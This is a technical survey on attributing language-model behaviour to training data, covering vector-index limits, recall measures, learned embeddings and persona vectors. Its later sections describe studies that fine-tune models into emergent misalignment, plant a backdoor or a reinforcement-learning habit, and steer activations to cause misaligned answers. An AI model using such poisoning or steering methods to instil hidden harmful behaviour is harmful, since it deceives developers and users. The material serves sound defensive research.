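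Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search*. For every standard graph index, there are datasets on which the search has to examine a fixed share of the collection, however loose an approximation the user accepts. Their example uses vectors of different lengths, all at right angles to each other. The squared distance between two such vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so whichever vector is the query, the others are in the same order of distance, from shortest to longest. The search therefore can't use the distances to decide which way to go.

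A collection of gradients resembles this if most documents are largely unrelated and their gradients vary widely in length. But the proof assumes that the vectors are at exact right angles to each other and that there are as many dimensions as documents. Real corpora contain clusters of related texts, which can guide a search.

Daliri and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to add artificial nodes that don't correspond to any document. In theory, a graph index with these nodes has guarantees comparable to those of hashing. A simple version that adds cluster centres to DiskANN improved its performance on several standard datasets.

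### Why gradients are hard to index

Vector databases typically hold vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a heavily compressed gradient may still have 65,536. In so many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, and even a relevant document's gradient may point only slightly towards the query.

A few very long gradients make this worse. The conversion to nearest neighbours divides every document's gradient by the length of the longest one. If one gradient is 50 times as long as a typical one, a typical document can't score above 0.02, even if its gradient points exactly towards the query. *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) notes that hashing guarantees for inner products depend on the longest vector in the collection. Neyshabur and Srebro prove that no hash of this kind can work for vectors of unlimited length.

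With such low scores, a guarantee about distance may not rule out any documents. If the best document scores 0.02, its distance from the query is √(2 − 2 × 0.02) = 1.4. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, which is only 1.43 times as far. A search guaranteed to get within twice the smallest distance could therefore return any document in the corpus, including the one that most suppresses the behaviour. DiskANN's factor of three also rules out no documents whenever the best score is below about 0.78.

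Small gaps between scores can also make recall a misleading measure of an index. In Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, influence was spread over so many sequences that neighbours in the ranking probably had almost equal scores. If an index returned ten documents that score 0.99 and missed ten that score 1.00, its recall would be zero, but a developer who deleted those it returned would lose only 1% of the predicted effect. The total score of the returned documents is a better measure for her.

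How serious these problems are depends on the lengths and scores in a pretraining corpus. There is indirect evidence for long outliers. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* cites earlier findings that examples that rank highly for many queries tend to have a high loss, and that confidently predicted examples have small gradients.

TrackStar scales every document's gradient to the same length, so the nearest neighbour is the best match. But this discards the size of each document's effect.

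RelatIF deliberately makes a similar adjustment, dividing a document's influence on the query by a measure of its influence on itself. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) offers an explanation of why this method selects fewer outliers. Having fewer outliers helps someone who wants to read relevant examples. A developer who wants to delete documents could search by gradient direction and then rescore the results using the full-length gradients, but she would miss documents whose gradients are long and only loosely aligned with the query's.

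### Three kinds of recall

Recall against the estimator, the true effect and labels each take different work to measure.

| Recall against | Wanted documents | What it takes to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator | The k with the highest scores | Scores for the whole corpus |
| The true effect | The k whose removal would change the query most | Retraining without each document |
| Labels | Those that a person or program marked as relevant | Labels for the corpus, or planted examples |

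Theorems about indexes concern recall against the estimator at best. If the index holds compressed gradients, they concern only the scores computed from those.

Suppose the developer wants the 100 documents with the largest true effects, and the estimator's top 100 includes 60 of them. Her search returns 100 documents, 95 of which are in the estimator's top 100. At worst, the five it missed were all documents she wanted and their replacements were not, so she gets 55 of the documents she wanted. At best, she wanted none of the five but all of their replacements, so she gets 65. The search therefore has 95% recall against the estimator's top 100, but 55% to 65% recall against the true top 100.

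If the search loses documents at random and the replacements are useless, it would find 57 of the right documents on average. A perfect search would find 60. If the estimator instead had 80 of the right documents in its top 100, the same imperfect search would find 76 on average, so the developer has more to gain from a better estimator than from a better index.

Recall against labels is a different measure. If 50 documents state the fact in the query and the list contains 45 of them, this recall is 90%, and it could be 90% with any of the figures above.

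### What random checks can rule out

The developer could test her search by scoring a random sample of the documents it didn't return. Suppose it missed m documents that score higher than some of those on her list. If she samples a fraction f of the unreturned documents, the chance of drawing none of the m is about (1 − f)^m. If she finds none, she can say with 95% confidence that the number missed is less than

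ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a billion unreturned documents, this gives:

| Documents scored | Share of the corpus | Misses still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2,994 |
| 10 million | 1% | 298 |
| 100 million | 10% | 28 |
| 393 million | 39.3% | 5 |
| 950 million | 95% | 0 |

Even if a million checks find no missed documents, the search could have missed up to about 3,000, so the 100 documents on her list might include none of the estimator's real top 100. To show that the search missed no more than five, she would have to score 39% of the corpus, which is so much that she might as well score all of it.

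She can do much better if she has already stored the gradients and only wants to test an index. She can read the full store once to find the exact top 100 for each query in a test batch, then compare them with what the index returned. If average recall over 1,000 random test queries is 95%, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the long-run average above 91% with 95% confidence, assuming that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The bound doesn't guarantee recall for any single query, and an unusual behaviour under investigation may well be unlike the test set.

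Another possibility is a limit on how high the unscored documents could score. If all the gradients in a cluster lie within a distance r of its centre c, none of their scores can exceed

u · c + |u| × r

Suppose the last document on the list scores 3. If u has length 2, u · c is 0.5 and r is 1, nothing in the cluster can score above 2.5, so the search can safely skip the cluster. This works when clusters are tight, but if the gradients in a cluster are nearly perpendicular and have length 10, most of them are about 10 away from the centre. The limit is then about 20, so the search can't skip the cluster. The developer also has to compute every gradient once to find r.

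If a score that takes little compute could show where the missed documents are likely to be, the developer could sample more heavily there. For example, if 90% of the misses were in the 1% of the corpus that matches the query's topic, scoring those 10 million documents would find that 90%. But this assumes that the first score works, which is usually what she wants to test.

None of these results guarantees a minimum recall, measured against the true effect, for a language-model corpus. Such a guarantee would have to bound the combined error from compression, search and the estimator, but the theorems about indexes cover only search.

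*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes how one party, the verifier, can check attribution scores computed by another, the prover. The prover does the computationally intensive work of scoring every training example. The verifier then checks whether the scores predict the results of retraining about as well as any additive scores could. To do this, the verifier estimates the smallest possible prediction error from a limited number of retrained models, without computing the best scores. For a permitted error of ε, the number of models is proportional to 1/ε³ and doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

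This could help an auditor who doesn't trust a developer's scores, but it doesn't show that the top of the ranking is right. Suppose the optimal scores give one document an effect of 0.02 goblins and the prover sets it to zero. With random half-size subsets, this raises the average squared error by only 0.25 × 0.02² = 0.0001. The prover could make this mistake for many documents and still pass. If the documents' effects aren't additive, even the best additive scores may predict the results of retraining poorly.

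### Keyword shortlists

Grosse and colleagues used keyword shortlists for some queries, which could miss influential documents because, as they found, large models draw on texts that share ideas with the query rather than words. A keyword search for a Korean query would rarely select an English document, yet English documents did influence Korean queries in the largest model.

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a filter would miss. They ranked 100,000 documents for 100 prompts with both EKFAC and BM25, a standard keyword ranking that does not use the model. Their results for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model give the recall of a BM25 shortlist, meaning the share of EKFAC's top 100 documents that it contains.

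| Documents on the BM25 shortlist | Share of the 100,000 documents | Share of EKFAC's top 100 it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 28% |
| 20,000 | 20% | about 65% |

BM25 does far better than chance, since a random shortlist of 1,000 documents would contain only 1% of EKFAC's top 100. But even a BM25 shortlist with a fifth of the documents misses about a third of that top 100. For a billion documents, a fifth would be 200 million, which is too many for a shortlist, though the same percentages may not apply at that scale.

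Agreement was higher in the reverse test, where EKFAC ranked 34% of BM25's top 100 in its own top 1,000 and about 80% in its top 20,000. Anders and colleagues suggest exploiting this difference by filtering with BM25 and then refining with influence. The refining step does remove irrelevant keyword matches. For a query about opening locked doors, BM25's third result was a document about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, which EKFAC ranked 9,772nd. However, the filter also has to keep the documents that EKFAC would rank highly, and the two methods agree less on those.

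They tested filtering more directly by mixing each query's top 100 documents by EKFAC with 100 random ones and scoring them all with BM25. Given one document of each kind, BM25 scored the EKFAC document higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the reverse test, EKFAC scored BM25's documents higher 83% of the time. The 63% figure may slightly understate BM25's performance, because the test pooled all the queries and BM25 scores aren't comparable between queries.

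EKFAC's rankings also ignored the sign of the influence, so some of its top documents may have made the response less likely. Keyword overlap can't distinguish those documents from the ones that made it more likely.

Agreement ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. Keyword filtering is probably adequate for a query about a named person or an unusual phrase. It works least well for a query about a general habit such as whimsy, where the developer doesn't know which words to look for.

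### Embeddings trained to predict influence

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, usually so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. A researcher can instead train an embedding so that similarity reflects influence. She then needs no gradients for the rest of the corpus, and the embeddings are short enough to search with an ordinary index.

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) trains an embedding to imitate a slow estimator. The slow method makes an image generator unlearn one of the images it generated, using EKFAC to estimate the curvature, and then measures how much worse the model gets at reproducing each training image. This takes two hours per query for 100,000 training images. The researchers generated 5,000 images, used the slow method to rank 10,000 training images for each, and trained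 the embedding to predict those ranks. Searching with the embedding takes a few seconds.

They measured the fast method's recall against the slow estimator's ranking of all the training images for 110 new queries. To test the true effect of a group of images, they also removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 and retrained the generator. On these measures, the fast method did at least as well as existing methods. They did not run the retraining test on Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, because it would have taken too much compute.

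Their training data has a weakness, however. The 10,000 training images for each query were the ones that looked most like the generated image. To train the embedding to recognise irrelevant images, the researchers sometimes added a random image from outside this group and ranked it last. If an influential image doesn't resemble the query, this procedure trains the embedding to rank it last too, so the search repeats the shortlist's mistakes.

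*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which avoids this problem by learning from retraining. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model separately on each of 10,000 random sets of 1,000 examples. They measured each resulting model's loss on thousands of other examples, then trained a small text encoder to predict which of two sets would give the lower loss. AirRep's score for a single example is an ordinary inner product, but when it scores a group, it gives extra weight to the examples most similar to the query instead of adding up their scores.

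The table compares AirRep's LDS on fine-tuning data with that of LoGRA and of GTE-Small, the general-purpose encoder from which AirRep started.

| Test data | AirRep | LoGRA | GTE-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (language tasks) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Tulu (mixed instructions) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| SafeRLHF (safe and unsafe answers) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

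The training clearly helped, because GTE-Small predicted almost nothing on three of the four datasets. AirRep's advantage over LoGRA comes mostly from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small did as well as LoGRA using only ordinary text similarity and no information about the model.

AirRep stores 384 numbers per example, compared with 18,432 for LoGRA in this test. At two bytes per number, embeddings for a billion documents would take about 770 GB, and a 30-million-parameter encoder can compute them far faster than a large model can compute gradients. This makes AirRep attractive for search, but a good LDS doesn't show that it finds the right individual documents.

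A text encoder's output also doesn't depend on the model under investigation. If two models give the same answer to the same prompt, AirRep will return the same documents for both, even if they learned the answer from different parts of the corpus. Sun and colleagues report that AirRep works on models other than the one used to train it, which suggests that training data often has similar effects on different models. However, a developer with an unusual problem may be looking for what makes her model different from others.

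### Retrieval without a causal claim

Some systems search the training data without estimating influence. OLMoTrace searches the multi-trillion-token training data of OLMo 2 for word sequences that also appear in the model's output. According to Anders and colleagues, it works in real time and ranks the documents it finds with BM25, and its developers report fairly high agreement between this ranking and human judgements of relevance.

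Searching for exact phrases is useful for checking whether the model has copied a sentence or where a claim appears in the corpus. It also avoids the problems of approximate search, because a phrase either occurs in a document or doesn't. But a match doesn't show that the model learned the phrase from that document, or that deleting the document would change the output.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* searches for training passages by their internal representations instead of their wording. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, also breaks down each output into contributions from human-readable concepts. A user who dislikes an output can look up the concepts behind it, read similar training passages to understand the problem, and then strengthen or weaken a concept without changing the training data. An error in the retrieved list therefore matters less than it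 would for a developer who plans to delete the documents and retrain.

### Whether the top documents are worth finding

Finding every document the estimator ranks highest is of little use if those documents are poor explanations. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* tested this with 86,600 fine-tuning examples and 1,000 queries. It selected up to 25 examples for each query and measured how well a combination of their gradients could reconstruct the query's gradient. Common selection methods, such as taking the highest-scoring examples, often did worse than random selection. The test measures how informative the examples are together, not the effect of deleting them, so a bad result doesn't prove that the individual scores are wrong.

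The researchers improved the results by choosing from the top 100 with a rule that rewards both high influence and coverage of the other candidates. Tailor and colleagues instead avoid repetition by adjusting the query vector after each choice, to account for what the chosen example already explains, and then searching again. Each round is an inner product search, so a vector database could in principle run it, although they didn't build one. Their score squares the inner product, so every round has to search for both u and −u. A developer looking for documents to delete would use only the results for u, because those for −u suppress the behaviour.

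Choosing a few varied examples from a larger pool also makes recall less important. If ten of the top 100 documents are near-copies of the same page, the search can miss nine of them without affecting what the reader learns.

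## Tracing behaviours and persona shifts to training data

A developer who wants to trace a fact can start from one sentence, such as one that gives a poet's birth year. She can compute the model's loss on that sentence, use its distinctive words as search terms, and check whether a document states the same fact. A behaviour such as flattering users is harder to trace because it appears in thousands of answers that may share no distinctive words, and no single answer captures it. The developer has to choose a numerical measure of flattery before she can score any documents.

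### Turning a behaviour into a number

The simplest quantity to trace back to training data is the loss on one sample response. But most of the words in a flattering answer about gardening are about gardening, so gardening documents can rank highly even if they have little to do with flattery.

In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of even-handed opinions and hateful or conspiratorial ones, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended violence, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often recognise, and added up each group's influence on the answer's loss. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief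 and food. The legal terms match the asides, but none of the three topics has much to do with revenge.

When they measured influence on an "evil" direction in the model's activations instead, the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society. Almost all of that influence came from the bad half of the data. This is only one answer, so it shows what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

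Averaging the loss over many responses partly cancels out the differences in their topics. But whatever the responses have in common remains, including fluent English and the habit of giving advice as well as the behaviour being traced.

Another possibility is to have a second language model judge the answers. The judge sees only finished text, so the developer can't calculate a gradient through its verdict. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, get round this by sampling ten answers to each of 44 questions and scoring each answer from 0 (misaligned with human values) to 9 (aligned). They combine the answers' gradients like this:

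sum over answers of (score − average score for that question) × gradient of the answer's log-probability

Suppose three answers to a question score 8, 5 and 2, so their weights are 3, 0 and −3. Let their gradients be (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects writing advice in English and the second reflects being well-meaning. The weighted sum is (0, 6). The part that all the answers share cancels, leaving only the difference between good and bad answers.

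The remaining option is to measure a direction in the model's activations, as Kowal and colleagues did for "evil".

| Measurement | What the developer needs | Documents it may wrongly favour |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on one response | One answer that shows the behaviour | Those on the same topic as the answer |
| Average loss over many responses | Many answers that show the behaviour | Those that teach anything the answers share |
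| Judge's score | Good and bad answers, and a judge | Those that teach whatever the judge mistakes for the behaviour |
| Direction in the activations | Contrasting answers and access to the model's internals | Those that match something that merely accompanies the behaviour |

### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

A persona shift is a change in a model's general character that goes beyond what its training examples literally show. The standard test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also produced answers in favour of enslaving humans.

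In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models by fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, sampled 30 answers to each, and had a judge rate the answers for alignment and coherence. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned. When they fine-tuned the same models on good advice from the same fields, no model gave more than one such answer in 240.

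This is a convenient test for attribution. The datasets contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can retrain the model on different subsets. A keyword search would also help little, because bad medical advice doesn't mention enslaving anyone.

One leading explanation is that models learn to represent harmful characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens those representations. If so, a researcher could measure the shift inside the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

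A simple way to find such a direction is to average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. If the averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction is (4, 0). Its second number is 0 because that average is the same with or without the trait. The dot product of this direction with the activations on a new answer measures how strongly the answer shows the trait.

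A direction can track a trait without controlling it. Researchers test for control by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. When Vetter and colleagues steered with sparse autoencoder features, the strongest one made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features they had selected as promising caused misalignment, and the features that changed most during fine-tuning were no more likely to do so than the others. A developer should try steering with a direction before using it as a query.

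### From influence functions to a probe score

Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues' method, estimates how a training example affects the strength of a trait instead of the loss on a response. Let a(q) be the activations at one layer while the model processes a text q, and let v be the trait direction. The strength of the trait is

f(q) = v · a(q)

Replacing the gradient of the query loss with the gradient of f gives

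C(z, q) = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the trait. Kowal and colleagues leave the sign out of their version. They use EKFAC for the curvature, and for q they use the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge rated highest for the trait. The score estimates an effect, but it has all the weaknesses of influence functions and takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence score.

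They then derive a much faster score by simplifying the formula.

1. Ignore the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇f(q) · ∇L(z).

2. Split both gradients at the chosen layer. Let J(x) be the table of how each activation on a text x responds to each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f(q) = J(q)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg, so the score is −vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ g.

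3. Replace J(q) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix too. The score is now −v · g, and the query text has disappeared from it.

4. Approximate −g. This is the direction in which the activations would have to move for the model to predict the training response better. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the difference between the activations on that response and those on the response the model would write by itself. The result is a score that Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used, the projection difference:

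v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

5. Drop the model's own response, which takes time to generate. This leaves the probe score, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter:

v · a(training response)

They describe the fast scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which is generous. Many attribution methods ignore curvature, but step 3 makes a stronger assumption. It replaces the matrix J(q) J(z)ᵀ, which describes how far a change learned from z carries over to q, with the identity matrix. This assumes that the change carries over fully, however different the two texts are. By step 5, the score measures only how strongly the training response itself shows the trait, so it retrieves examples that resemble the trait without estimating what training on them would do.

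The last step can also change the ranking. Suppose a villain's speech in a story scores 5.0 on the evil direction, and the speech the model would have written scores 4.8. Calmly worded but dangerous medical advice scores 3.0, and the good advice the model would have given instead scores 0.2. The vector filter ranks the speech first, but the projection difference ranks the medical advice first, by 2.8 to 0.2. The second ranking seems more sensible because the model had little to learn from the speech.

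### What retraining showed

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 |

These times leave out fitting the curvature, which only the two slow methods need, so the full difference is larger.

To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were good and half were bad. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a judge score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model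 more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the score rose from roughly 1% with the full dataset to around 10% with only the selected examples.

The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training examples resemble the bad answers the judge was used to detect. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, as step 3 of the derivation would lead us to expect. Wrong sums don't resemble evil text, so a probe for evil may not detect them, even if training on many of them changes the model's persona.

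For sycophancy, the projection difference performed better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so how far an example went beyond the model's usual answer mattered more.

The methods were also tested on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised the evil score only from about 0.5 to 2.3, and raised a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same 67 for instruction-following. This result is useful for choosing training data, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because the full dataset raised the evil score only slightly and most of the data was evidently redundant.

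A method could do well on the four-dataset test just by telling good examples from bad ones. A developer might not need attribution for that, since an ordinary classifier of harmful text could do it too.

### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues eliminated that shortcut by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of career advice that were all bad. They removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in several ways, and retrained twelve times for each, varying the seed and data order. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

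| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| 20% most influential, by EKFAC | about 40% |
| 20% least influential, by EKFAC | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The EKFAC scores therefore contain information about the effect of training that the classifier's harmfulness scores largely lack. They were informative throughout the ranking. When the researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time, misalignment generally fell from the most influential tenth to the least. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

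Filtering had a modest effect. A model trained without the worst fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and low-influence examples were far from harmless. Some of the difference may also come from how well the model learned the narrow task of giving bad career advice, since training on only the 20% least influential examples reduced such advice from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

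EKFAC did only slightly better than ranking examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the query gradient, a method that doesn't use curvature. For this query, a developer could avoid most of the work by using the simpler method and get nearly as good a result.

A second experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. EKFAC was noticeably worse at separating them, yet filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much. Recall against the labels would have favoured WildGuard, although the labels did not determine how examples affected the model's behaviour.

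The most influential examples also differed between models. Two training runs of the same model with different seeds gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for bad career or educational advice. In retraining experiments, OLMo's own scores also generally worked better for filtering its data than scores from Qwen or Llama models. A list of the most dangerous examples computed for one model would therefore be much less useful to developers of other models.

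Nobody knows exactly what distinguishes the influential examples from the rest. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for properties such as subtlety, potential harm and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

An attribution method can also score well for reasons unrelated to the query. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for responses it wrote. He planted a habit by giving extra reward to some early responses that contained a nonsense word. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without using a query, found the planted responses more than four times as often as chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. The extra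 rewards had made the gradients larger. The study tested only one small model and an artificial habit, but other researchers could easily include a ranking that ignores the query as a control.

### An unplanned behaviour in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a behaviour that nobody planted. OLMo 2's preference training used 378,341 pairs of answers. A pool of 20 language models wrote the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them. Each pair contained the highest-graded answer to a prompt, marked as preferred, and a random one of the others, marked as rejected. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused almost all of a certain group of harmful requests. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to them 7.6% of the time, because of details in the wording that should have made no difference.

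The method represents both the change in behaviour and each training pair as directions in the activations:

behaviour vector = a(answer after preference training) − a(answer before it)

pair vector = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

The researchers run all four answers through the model as it was before preference training and average the activations over each answer's tokens. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the unwanted change. If the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the score's sign. The highest-scoring pairs had similarities of just under 0.6.

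To look for behaviours they had not specified, the researchers randomly sampled user prompts and training pairs. They computed the similarity between each prompt's behaviour vector and each pair's vector, then reordered the resulting table to put similar rows and columns together. One cluster showed the model learning to use more bold text, and another showed it learning to give longer replies to greetings. Direct measurements confirmed both changes. Bold text became about six times as common, and the average reply to a greeting grew from about 20 tokens to 34. A third cluster linked training pairs in which the preferred response complied to harmful prompts that the model had begun to answer.

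The researchers originally noticed the specific behaviour in prompts that shared an unusual format, according to their web version of *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. That last cluster mixed these prompts with other harmful requests, and the researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have identified the behaviour.

To rank the preference pairs, they averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts into a single probe. Adding this probe to the earlier model's activations made it show the behaviour in 29% of its answers to the relevant prompts, but barely changed its answers to other harmful requests. They compared the probe with LESS, a gradient method, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after removing the top-ranked pairs and repeating preference training.

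| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

The probe outperforms both alternatives only when the researchers remove 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset. Both alternatives did better for a developer who wants a short list. The published error margins cover differences between prompts but not between training runs, and random removal alone gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%. Gaps of less than a percentage point could therefore be noise.

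Switching the preferred and rejected answers in the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced the rate further, to 1.7%. But switching 30,000 random pairs also reduced it, to 5.0%, so more than a third of the behaviour disappeared without any attribution. Switching so many labels may weaken preference training as a whole, which would be consistent with the model's results on a mathematics test. Its score fell from 72.5% to about 68% whichever method was used to choose the pairs, while removing pairs caused no such drop.

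Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts used to build it, the researchers started with 8,000 candidates. For each candidate, they sampled 100 answers from each of two models with the detail that triggered the behaviour and 100 without it, so they had to generate and score 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

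Removing whole sources reduced harmful answers the most. The researchers looked for language models whose preferred answers were unusually common among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair that involved any of the worst four. With a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately, this cut harmful answers by 85%. The other ranking methods picked different sets of four, and removing any of those sets also brought the rate of harmful answers down to 3.3% or less. The researchers did not compare these results with removing four models chosen at random. The intervention was drastic, since any four models would appear in about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had contributed equally.

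The probe retrieves pairs by resemblance, and its score does not predict how much the model would change. Retraining confirms that the retrieved pairs matter as a group, but it does not confirm that they are ranked correctly.

### Where a model's values come from

Fine-tuning may only strengthen a persona that the model acquired in pretraining. To look for the persona's source, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment when used for steering. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agents recurred in the top documents.

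These documents were again retrieved by resemblance, and fine-tuning models on them did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or phrasing of the examples evidently mattered as well as their subject.

The result doesn't rule out the web documents as a cause, however. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a substitute corpus. The documents may also have had more influence during pretraining, when the model was still learning the concept of a villain.

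The stages after pretraining are easier to study in OLMo 3, because Ai2 has published the data and the intermediate models. Of these stages, instruction fine-tuning and preference training changed the values in the model's answers the most. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious, preference training partly reversed this, and the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Many apparently separate values changed together because they all depended on how readily the model refused a request.

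Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, predicted changes of this kind from OLMo 3's preference data before a full training run. Goodfire traced part of the decline in refusals to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance with a harmful request, then changed the data to test the explanation. It also found that preference training had made OLMo 3 more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a behaviour researchers would be unlikely to test for. Ai2 gives no figures for how much the targeted changes helped. The same kind of ranking does not always work. When Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the probe method to OLMo 3's sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, filtering had little effect.

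A ranking always puts some examples first, even if they explain little. OLMo 2's preference data included many pairs that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the clustering matched some of them to the same prompts on which the model had learned to comply. To explain why the pairs that favoured compliance outweighed those that favoured refusal, the developer needs to estimate how much each group contributed in total. Neither a list of the pairs that favoured compliance nor their similarity scores provide that estimate.

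## Behaviours that no small set of examples explains

A list of the 100 most influential training examples is useful only if those examples account for much of the total effect. When Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model's fine-tuning data, deleting the top-ranked 10% of examples nearly eliminated the backdoor. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested the same approach on behaviours that nobody had planted. It is some of the best evidence that no small set of examples explains certain behaviours.

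### A test with a known answer

Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a case where they knew which examples were to blame. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, and fine-tuned a model on all 12,000. Four methods then ranked the examples:

- EKFAC estimated each example's influence.
- A probe measured how strongly the model's activations on an example showed the trait.
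- An activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on the example with how it had shifted them on test questions.
- A judge, the language model Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

For each method, the researchers removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

| Ranking method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
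|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EKFAC did little better than random removal. Its lead was 1.8 percentage points, and with 800 answers per model, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.7. The activation method removed fewer of the risky examples than EKFAC but reduced misalignment far more. Either it removed the more damaging ones, or the difference is partly noise from retraining.

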